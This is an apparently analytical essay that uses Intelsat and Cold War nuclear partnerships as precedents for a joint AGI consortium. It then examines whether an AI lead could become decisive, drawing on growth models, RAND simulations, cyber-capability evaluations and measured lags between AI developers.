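Intelsat's members put in capital and paid for the service they used. In return they received a share of the profits and free access to all of its inventions and technical data. Votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion. Forethought says this guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%, but the initial American share it gives, 60.1%, would have shrunk to 49.9%. Other accounts give an initial share of 61%, which fits better because it would have shrunk to 50.6%.

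Important decisions at Intelsat needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If a dispute over matters such as budgets or launches lasted more than 60 days, the additional share needed fell to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that much, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

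The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival network but realised that they lacked the technology. The interim agreements did not allow separate regional systems, and from 1965 American policy also barred non-Intelsat communications satellites from being launched in the United States. Western Europe had no suitable rocket, so this made a rival network very hard to launch. The allies accepted American control in exchange for a promise to renegotiate.

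The new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% however much the United States used the system, removed COMSAT as manager by 1979, and set out a procedure for members to set up separate systems. Members that wanted their own satellites did not have to give up their stake in the shared ones. France and Germany launched their Symphonie satellite in 1974, on an American rocket. Europe had its own launcher, Ariane, by 1979 and a regional network, Eutelsat, a few years later. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat too.

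Competition and fibre-optic cables drove down Intelsat's prices, and the end of the Cold War removed much of its political purpose. Its members privatised it in 2001.

### What Hadshar and MacAskill conclude for AGI

Hadshar and MacAskill see Intelsat as proof that several states can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. They also think it shows that the leading state can keep primary control while giving its allies a real say, and that a small group can move quickly if it signs an interim agreement first. They do not argue that a joint AGI project is desirable overall.

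Forethought acknowledges that the stakes are much higher for AI than for satellite communications. It puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at over $600 billion, and expects AGI to matter far more to armies. It argues that a larger prize could make agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a great deal. That is a good reason to join but a weaker reason to stay, because taking the whole prize would also be worth more. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' promises once one of them had an overwhelming lead.

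Intelsat's renegotiation was also easier than an AGI project's might be. Everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States was trading away influence it would probably have lost anyway. Hadshar and MacAskill note that the United States might refuse such a trade if it expected its lead in AI to grow. It might also agree and then change its mind. "Intelsat for AGI" would delay its permanent settlement until as late as five years after AGI arrives, when the leading member might need its partners least.

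A common objection is that a joint AI project would spread dangerous technology, since more governments and contractors would have access to it. Intelsat gave its technical data to every member, and doing the same with model weights would let any member run the model on its own. Defenders answer that an AI project could admit few members, insist on strict security and give each founder only an encrypted piece of the weights. They add that some spread would be welcome because it keeps power from concentrating, and that member states would have less reason to build frontier AI themselves. Intelsat's history weakens the last claim, because France and Germany were members with full access to its data and still launched their own satellite within ten years.

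They gained a satellite of their own, and the shared network kept working for everyone else. The table shows what a departing member could expect from each venture.

| Venture | What it could take | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Published results and the skills of its scientists | Its vote, early access to data, industrial contracts and any claim on past payments |
| ITER | Licences that its former partners also hold | Its vote and its part in running the machine, while still owing its share of construction |
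| Intelsat | Technical data already received and its own ground stations | Its vote and its share of future profits and inventions |

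## What happened to partnerships in nuclear weapons?

The atomic bomb could win a war, unlike anything CERN, ITER or Intelsat offered their members, and its builders understood this before they had one. In July 1941 the Maud Committee, a group of British scientists, judged a uranium bomb practicable and likely to lead to "decisive results in the war", according to the British Academy's *Chronology*. Several governments later shared this technology or promised to. Their partnerships were looser than a consortium because they did not own their bomb plants jointly, but the partners believed the prize was enormous.

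### The Quebec Agreement

In 1941, when Britain was ahead in nuclear weapons research, President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. The British showed no enthusiasm because they thought their science was better, Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, argued that whoever had a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. However much he trusted his neighbour (the United States), he told Churchill, "I am very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy."

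A year later Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot plant, while the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, advised Churchill to move the work to the United States while Britain's research was still worth something. Now the Americans were reluctant, and Roosevelt and Churchill did not sign the Quebec Agreement until 19 August 1943.

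The United States and Britain agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. Neither would pass information to a third party unless both agreed. Because the United States was paying for most of the plants, Britain gave up any post-war commercial benefit beyond what the American president considered fair. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would oversee the work. Scientists in the two countries would exchange research fully, but the committee would decide case by case what they could share about the design and operation of large plants, which Britain would need to know about if it ever built a bomb at home.

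The agreement had no end date, and the two sides later read it differently. Churchill told the House of Commons that the promise never to use the bomb against each other showed that the agreement reached far beyond the war. The American official Arneson wrote in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that the agreement's only purpose had been to finish the weapon during the war.

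In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and initialled a short memorandum. It promised full nuclear collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" after Japan's defeat, until both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt told hardly anyone. After he died in April 1945, the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for one. Churchill's reply, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, enclosed a photograph of the text.

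### Congress ends the exchange

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a note in favour of "full and effective cooperation". Within months they disagreed about what the phrase meant. Britain had decided to build reactors to make plutonium, the other material for bombs, and asked for American help. Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain was entitled to it because it had given up its own project during the war. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it included plans for plutonium plants. American negotiators pointed out that the UN Charter might require them to register any new agreement, which could upset the talks on international control of the bomb.

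Congress then passed the US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which became law in August and is usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. It barred exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also created "restricted data", a category covering the manufacture of weapons, the production of bomb material and the use of that material for power. Anyone who disclosed such data to help a foreign nation faced up to 20 years in prison, and a jury could recommend death if the aim was to injure the United States.

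McMahon's first draft allowed some scientific exchange. According to Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013), the secrecy provision was added in April, two months after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the joint project. Only new treaties approved by the Senate or new agreements approved by Congress could override the final Act, so the two wartime agreements had no force against it.

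Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). In January 1952, Churchill showed McMahon the text at the British embassy in Washington, and McMahon confirmed publicly that year that his committee had known nothing of the agreements when it drafted the law. In an angry Commons debate, Churchill said McMahon had told him at once that there would have been no Act if the committee had seen the text (Hansard, 1954). Churchill blamed Attlee for not showing the Americans the agreement, and Attlee replied that informing senators was the American government's job.

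McMahon may have been sincere, but other senators reacted very differently once they knew. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that in November 1947 Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper told officials that they wanted the consent clause removed. Vandenberg added that he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the government failed to remove the clause and obtain more of Britain's uranium. Earlier disclosure might therefore have caused an earlier quarrel instead of a milder Act.

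Uranium was Britain's main bargaining chip. Britain and the United States had divided new supplies equally since July 1946, and Britain had built up about 3,200 tons, more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. British negotiators arrived in Washington with orders not to ship any of it. By January 1948 they had agreed to run down most of the stockpile and to let the United States take all the Belgian Congo's uranium for two years. They also gave up Britain's right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. In exchange, Britain got technical information in nine agreed areas, within the limits of the Act. The Under Secretary of State told Congress in his *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948) that the exchange seemed "heavily loaded in our favor".

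Under the Hyde Park memorandum, collaboration should have continued until both sides agreed to end it. Britain agreed to new terms only in January 1948, when the United States had already withheld its help for almost two years. On the memorandum's wording, the United States therefore broke the agreement, though most of the people responsible did not know the memorandum existed. "Intelsat for AGI" would rest on a treaty, which is a much better foundation than a secret memorandum. But a later Act of Congress can override a treaty in American domestic law, so the protection would not be permanent.

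Attlee tried to recover some say over the bomb in December 1950, during the Korean War. Truman said he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked for this in writing, Truman refused, saying that writing it down would not make a man's word any better, according to Jessup and Arneson in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*. American officials then asked the British to delete the spoken promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own.

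### Britain builds its own bomb

Britain had begun hedging before Congress acted. In December 1945 a cabinet committee approved a plutonium reactor at Windscale, in north-west England. In October 1946 the two main economic ministers objected to spending £30–40 million over five years on an enrichment plant as well. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin overruled them, saying that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers secretly authorised work on the weapon itself, at a meeting to which the economic ministers were not invited.

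The decision to build a British bomb went against American wishes and committed money Britain did not have, according to British government historians in *What's the Context?* (2022). NATO did not yet exist, so Britain could not count on American protection, and Bevin refused to accept an American monopoly. The historians add that Washington knew how much British scientists had learned on the Manhattan Project. That knowledge made Britain the country most likely to build the next bomb, and the US government saw no advantage in helping it. Britain's part in the joint project had therefore made the US less willing to keep working with it.

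One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy. The first of a British team of 19 reached Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in December 1943. Fuchs later worked there and passed what he learned about the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949. As with Khan's theft from Urenco, the most valuable secrets went to a state outside the partnership. Fuchs's exposure in February 1950 also ended any remaining chance of a new joint programme between Britain and the United States.

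Britain tested a bomb on 3 October 1952, a little over six years after the McMahon Act, and so reached the stage the United States had reached in 1945. On 1 November the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with a yield of 10.4 megatons, about 400 times that of the British bomb. Britain decided in 1954 to build hydrogen bombs too, partly to keep some influence over what the United States did with its own. Its first test, in May 1957, produced less than a third of the intended yield. A test that November reached 1.8 megatons.

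By then the Americans wanted help. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and within three weeks President Eisenhower had promised to seek a change in the law. Congress changed it in June 1958, and the two governments signed a new agreement on 3 July, *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958). It let them exchange weapon designs and allowed Britain to buy a submarine reactor and fuel for it. In it, the governments recorded that both countries had made "substantial progress" in atomic weapons. The wording mattered because the amended American law allowed design secrets to go only to allies that had made such progress on their own. Britain got back into the partnership largely by showing that it could make progress without American help, although Sputnik and the good relations between Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan,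 the new prime minister, also helped.

The new partnership was less equal than the one Churchill thought he had signed. Under the 1958 agreement, each government shares only what it judges safe, and neither may transfer complete weapons. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the United States supplied Britain with detailed hydrogen bomb designs from 1958 onwards, and concludes that Washington gained substantial power over British nuclear policy. When Britain bought American Polaris missiles at the end of 1962, Edward Heath warned that the Americans might cancel the deal if the two governments ever disagreed badly. The defence minister replied that Britain could not afford to develop its own alternative. The arrangement has lasted nonetheless, and the two governments amended the agreement again in July 2024, according to a text compiled by the International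 Panel on Fissile Materials.

### Soviet aid to China

The Soviet Union promised more than the United States ever had. Under an agreement of 15 October 1957, it was to give China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make more. Soviet engineers were already helping China find uranium and would help it build an enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had survived an attempt to remove him that June and wanted Mao Zedong's support at a meeting of communist parties in November.

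Mao wanted the technology but did not want to share control of it. In 1958 the Soviet Union asked to build a radio station on the Chinese coast to communicate with its submarines, and offered to pay 70 million of the 110 million roubles it would cost. China insisted on paying for everything and owning the station. That summer the Soviet ambassador suggested a joint submarine fleet. Mao took this as an attempt by the stronger partner to use joint ownership to control China's coast, and Khrushchev flew to Beijing to calm him down.

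In August 1958 China began shelling islands held by the rival government in Taiwan, which the United States protected. The Soviet leadership feared that a nuclear-armed China could drag the Soviet Union into a war it had not chosen. On 20 June 1959 Moscow told Beijing that it would not send the sample bomb or the data, citing its talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. China made the refusal public in August 1963, during a bitter exchange over the test ban that came out of those talks.

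In July 1960 Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet advisers from the whole Chinese economy. By China's count 1,390 experts left, and Moscow cancelled 343 contracts and 257 joint technical projects. The advisers in the nuclear programme took many of their blueprints with them, but the half-finished plants and the Chinese engineers they had trained stayed in China. China finished the Lanzhou enrichment plant and used its uranium in a bomb that it tested on 16 October 1964, just over five years after the Soviet refusal. Chinese scientists had named the project 596 after the date of that refusal, June 1959. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967.

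The Soviet break with China hurt the stronger partner much more than the American break with Britain had. Britain remained an ally and its bombs did not threaten the United States, whereas Chinese and Soviet troops were fighting on their border by 1969. The Soviet Union had given China enough help to become a nuclear power, then angered it by ending that help early.

### Which partners caught up

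In both the British and the Chinese case, the stronger partner ended the cooperation. It already had the most advanced plants and designs at home, so it could stop sharing without seizing anything. The weaker partners could not retaliate in kind, but they could build their own bombs, and each did so in five or six years. Other countries that lost a place in a nuclear partnership did not build bombs.

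| Excluded partner | Who broke off | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | United States, 1946 | Tested a bomb in 1952 |
| Canada | United States, 1946 | Kept to civil reactors |
| China | Soviet Union, 1959–60 | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Italy and West Germany | France, 1958 | Built no bombs |

Canada had housed a laboratory of the wartime project and had a small reactor running by September 1945, so it was probably as well placed to make bombs as any country except Britain. In December, its government said it had no intention of doing so. The plan in the last row barely started. In April 1958, the defence ministers of France, Italy and West Germany agreed to share the cost of an enrichment plant at Pierrelatte in southern France, with weapons in mind. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the arrangement after coming to power in June, and France built the plant alone.

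So exclusion led to a rival bomb where the excluded state badly wanted one and could pay for it. There are too few cases to tell how often that would happen. The partners that caught up also knew from the start that a bomb would work and roughly how, and they had years to build one without being attacked. Britain and China had a fixed target, a first working bomb. An AI developer that lost access to a joint cluster would be trying to catch a leader whose models might keep improving, and the leader's own AI might be speeding up that improvement.

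### The Baruch Plan

Some officials concluded that the only stable arrangement was joint ownership of the dangerous plants. Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected the idea in the first paragraph of the Hyde Park memorandum. After Nagasaki it looked more attractive, and in November 1945 Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King of Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly and called for a UN commission on atomic energy.

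An American committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, then proposed an international agency that would own or manage uranium mines, enrichment plants and the larger reactors everywhere, and license states to carry out only safe activities. It would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one state seized those on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs. The committee thought a state would need about a year to make bombs with seized plants, which would give the others time to respond. "Intelsat for AGI" would also divide its computing power among countries, but half would be in one of them.

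The scheme was meant to work once it was complete, but the transition was the difficult part. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* admits that states would need considerable time to adopt the plan and more time to put it into operation. During that period, the United States would still have bombs while other states would already be opening their mines and laboratories to inspection.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a tougher version to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days later. States would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Controls would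 come later, and the Security Council veto would stay.

Each side had a good reason to refuse the other's proposed order of steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits and give up its own bomb project while the Americans kept theirs. The agency would probably have a majority friendly to the United States, as the UN did then. If the United States withdrew halfway, the Soviet Union would be left with nothing. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its weapons first and would have no way to check what was happening inside the Soviet Union. If Moscow built bombs in secret, it could veto any punishment.

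Even a sincere American promise could not have removed the whole lead. The United States had fewer than a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and could easily have scrapped them, but its scientists would still have known how to make more, and its industry had already done so once. It was also unclear how sincere either side was. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, during the talks, and the Soviet Union was working on its own bomb as fast as it could. Brown thinks Britain would have supported Baruch's plan. The UN commission approved a report based on the plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which meant the plan had failed. Its failure is a clear example of a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it later.

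### Two keys and a lock

Joint control over finished weapons went better. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles, which could reach Moscow. The Royal Air Force owned and operated the missiles, while the United States kept ownership of the warheads, as American law required. To fire a missile, a British officer had to turn one key to start the launch, and an American officer had to turn another to arm the warhead. Either government could therefore prevent a nuclear strike by refusing to turn its key.

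This gave Britain more control than Truman's word had, because Thor could not be launched without a British officer. American bombers had been based in Britain since 1948 with no formal agreement about when they could attack, although their presence made the country a target. Even after the two governments agreed in 1951 that using the bases in an emergency would be a joint decision, nothing physically prevented an American bomber from taking off.

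Control by key depends on the guard who holds the key, however. In late 1960 members of Congress toured bases in Europe and found allied aircraft ready to take off with American bombs on board and a single American sentry beside them. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the tour, asked the national laboratories for a better safeguard. They produced the permissive action link, a coded switch inside the weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right number, which the United States holds. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in allied hands in Europe. Later versions disable themselves after too many wrong guesses.

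During the Cuban missile crisis that October, not all the weapons had locks. Kennedy worried about the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, which, like Thor, had two keys. He had orders sent to the American custodians to destroy or disable the weapons if anyone tried to fire them without his permission. This shows that having American custodians was useful, but also that the White House did not fully trust the keys.

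No ally has seized or fired an American nuclear weapon. As far as is publicly known, none has tried, so the record does not show how well the locks would withstand a determined host. The allies depended on American protection, and a stolen bomb would have been a poor substitute for it. A coded switch also does not protect the uranium or plutonium inside, which a thief could remove and put into its own weapon. That would take time and skill, and the owner would know which bomb was missing. A member that copied an AI model's weights in readable form could use them without that work, and nothing would be missing. This is one reason the locks proposed for AI clusters have to work differently.

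These arrangements also favoured the owner. The code kept an ally from using the bomb without the United States, but it did not give the ally any share in American weapons elsewhere. The Multilateral Force was meant to offer such a share. The United States raised the idea in 1960 and by 1963 was proposing 25 surface ships with eight Polaris missiles each. Several NATO members would own the fleet together, and each ship would have a crew from at least three countries so that no government could take one for itself. West Germany would have a place in the alliance's nuclear forces, and the United States hoped it would then have less reason to want its own bomb. Starting in 1964, an American destroyer sailed with a mixed crew for more than a year to show that sailors from different navies could run a ship together.

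The problem was control of the missiles, not the crews. Washington intended to keep a veto over firing them, so the Europeans would have paid for most of a force that they could not use without American consent. If Washington gave up the veto, Congress would probably have refused to take part, and the Soviet Union would have seen the force as giving West Germany a share of control over nuclear weapons. France rejected the scheme, and only West Germany was enthusiastic. President Johnson stopped pressing the allies in December 1964, and the idea faded as the superpowers began serious talks on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

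Britain had meanwhile suggested an Atlantic Nuclear Force, which would have combined its Polaris submarines with some American ones, but that never happened either. When Prime Minister Harold Wilson and two colleagues discussed it on 11 November 1964, they also worked out that Britain would need three submarines if NATO broke up.

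## Could a lead in AI become decisive, and how long do leads last?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but this did not stop the Soviet Union or Britain from building their own. Some researchers think a lead in AI could matter much more. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead, in technology and other areas, that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination". Sytsma (2026) defines an economic version in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. A country has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead until rivals can hardly catch up. Such a country might still be unable to force others to obey it.

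If a member of an AI consortium expected to gain a decisive lead by taking the cluster for itself, it would have a strong reason to do so. It would gain far less if its partners were likely to catch up within months.

### AI that does AI research

The fastest route to a decisive lead would be an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. A lab can improve its models only as fast as its researchers can think of ideas and test them. If AI could do all of their work, the lab could run thousands of copies at once. They would design a better model, which would then be better at designing the next one. Progress could slow because the easy ideas run out, and because adding researchers doesn't add the chips needed to test ideas on large models.

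Sytsma uses estimates by Eth and Davidson (2025), who think better methods have recently had the same effect as doubling computing power every six months. Once AI does the research, a doubling might take only one or two months.

Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another, and its progress becomes four times as fast when AI takes over its research. The second lab reaches the same point six months later and speeds up in the same way. By then, the first lab has made progress that would once have taken two years. The second lab is still six months behind, but the difference between their models is four times as large as before. A lag of a few months could therefore matter much more in a few years than it does now.

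Agents already do some of the work inside the AI companies, and by late 2026 AI systems were also producing original results in mathematics and computer science. Those fields may be easier for AI systems than AI research, because a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, while testing a new way to train models can occupy many chips for weeks.

Publicly available models had not shown an explosion by the spring of 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before they answer. Models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year. The top score rose by about 10 points in the seven months to April 2025 and by about 12 in the following year, so progress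 was fast but not speeding up. These scores leave out newer models, such as Claude Fable 5, and models the companies have not released.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson of Forethought considers a slower route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The country that led in AI might come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

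Economies now grow roughly exponentially. If the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times as large. AGI could change this because a country could turn its output directly into more labour by building chips and robots. More labour would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour, and the growth rate itself would rise as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

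*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the time in years and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* × *Y*, so the bigger economy always grows faster.

If *k* is 0.02 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, they grow at first by 4% and 2% a year. After 20 years the larger country's output is 10 and the smaller's is 1.7. After 24 years their outputs are 50 and 1.9. A year later the formula gives the larger country infinite output, which is impossible, so the formula can only describe a period before physical limits take effect. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

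Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away, because countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and the countries that produce the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away from the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

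The eightfold rise presumably applies to the ratio of United States output to the rest of the world's, because eight times its 25% share would be 200%. The ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of world output. The comparison with Britain is loose, since Britain started from a much smaller share and had more room to grow. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they would not need such a rise.

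No country makes everything it needs. To produce advanced chips alone, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The United States would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that kept it ahead.

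Davidson thinks the strongest objection is diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first developer to others by sale, copying, theft or independent discovery. Copying is easier than discovering, which helps explain why Japan and China grew so quickly in the 20th century. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single graph of its results made similar systems much easier to build. It would be hard to keep out every spy and hacker, and rivals could take apart any chip or robot they managed to buy.

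The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. AI would give the United States a lot of cheap cognitive labor, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to sell their models' services to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany. German factories would then build the new robots, and later generations would also start out in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban profitable sales and accept slower growth at home.

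He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states, though its members might fear that part of the bloc would later do the same to them.

A country might also use a temporary lead to claim resources that nobody owns yet, such as energy in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the energy available in space, it could keep that share even after its rivals had caught up in technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of the energy.

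Very few members of a consortium could use the growth route. A country with 2% of world output would end up with only 14% after the same eightfold rise, so it would need to grow much faster. To illustrate how much faster, Davidson calculates that a company starting with $1 trillion of machines and buildings would have to double them every month for nine months to own more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He would bet against machines copying themselves that quickly soon after AGI, though he later came to think it more plausible after an intelligence explosion.

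### RAND's 4,000 simulations

Sytsma built a mathematical model of when self-reinforcing growth would outrun diffusion. In the model, a leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI technology, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. When investment responds slowly, the model also includes a gap in other capital. Better technology encourages wider use, and wider use brings experience that improves the technology. The leader can spend its extra income on more hardware.

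Two equations make up the core of the model. Let *x* be the gap in technology and *z* the gap in use, both measured as logarithms of the ratio between leader and follower. Once the initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful,

yearly change in *x* = *a* × *x* + *b* × *z*

yearly change in *z* = *c* × *x* − *d* × *z*.

Here *b* is how much the leader learns from wider use, *c* is how strongly better technology widens use, and *d* is how quickly the gap in use closes by itself. The most important number is *a*. If it is negative, the follower copies faster than the leader can build on its lead. At −0.14, for example, the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. If *a* is positive, the technology gap widens by itself, as in an intelligence explosion.

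Both gaps shrink to zero only if *a* is negative and its size times *d* exceeds *b* × *c*. Suppose *a* is −0.2 and *d* is 0.2, so the size of *a* times *d* is 0.04. The lead fades if *b* and *c* are both 0.1, since their product is 0.01, but keeps growing if both are 0.3, since their product is 0.09. A lead can therefore become decisive without an intelligence explosion. A hardware shortage slows the leader but does not always protect the follower, because the richer side can buy more of the scarce hardware.

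Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. The table shows how often the lead was the kind that fades, and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Head start | Lead fades (fast investment) | Hundredfold gap (fast investment) | Lead fades (slow investment) | Hundredfold gap (slow investment) |
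|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

In the remaining runs, the gap kept growing, but so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changed how often the lead faded. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included an intelligence explosion, and they took about ten years on average to reach that gap. In almost all the others, the leader pulled away by spending its income on hardware.

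These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which made it positive in about 62.5% of the runs. Those runs assumed from the start that a technology lead reinforces itself, and under the model's equations every lead in them grows.

About 78% of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive *a* reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% (82) of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative *a*. Someone who gave self-reinforcement a 10% chance and accepted everything else in the model would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time, rather than the 51% across all runs. The result therefore depends mostly on whether AI research is self-reinforcing, which the model cannot determine.

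The upper limit of 0.50 is partly guesswork. Sytsma starts with AI making software progress four times as fast, then assumes that half of this progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the extra speed survives copying by rivals. The calculation gives the speed at which the gap widens, but the model multiplies this number by the size of the gap to get that speed. The two speeds are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

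The model leaves out wars, alliances and AI systems that escape control, and assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely. It also assumes that the follower does not catch up faster as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if the follower did, some leads that grow forever in the model would level off, though possibly at a very large gap. Sytsma also finds that a follower's countermeasures work much better early than late.

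### Cyberattacks and military force

AI could give a country power over others long before it had much effect on the economy. Software flaws are the clearest example, because an attacker can use one as soon as it has worked out how. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

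The best American models were well ahead of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, that summer, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government institutes that test AI. The institutes gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. On average, the best American models ran code of their own choosing in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, the best American models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17.

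That would be a large advantage in a conflict between states, though the simulated network had no active defenders. A country with such a lead could steal its rivals' model weights or sabotage their clusters, and so stay ahead for longer. It would lose some of this advantage as its targets repaired their software. To dominate the world, it would also have to deal with other countries' nuclear weapons, and these tests do not measure whether AI could help with that.

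### How quickly rivals have caught up

The leads that outsiders can measure have been short. At the end of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score in Epoch AI's index, 2.7 points ahead of Google's best model and 3.2 ahead of Anthropic's. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, those leads amount to between two and three months, and are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. By mid-June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led a different index, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026).

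Open-weight models are somewhat further behind. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the most recent date when no closed model had been clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. An earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025 found a lag of three months, so the gap has widened slightly. Epoch AI also found that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within a year.

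Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found similar gaps. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

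The lag is much the same in cyberattacks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months for recent open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months, using a different set of tests.

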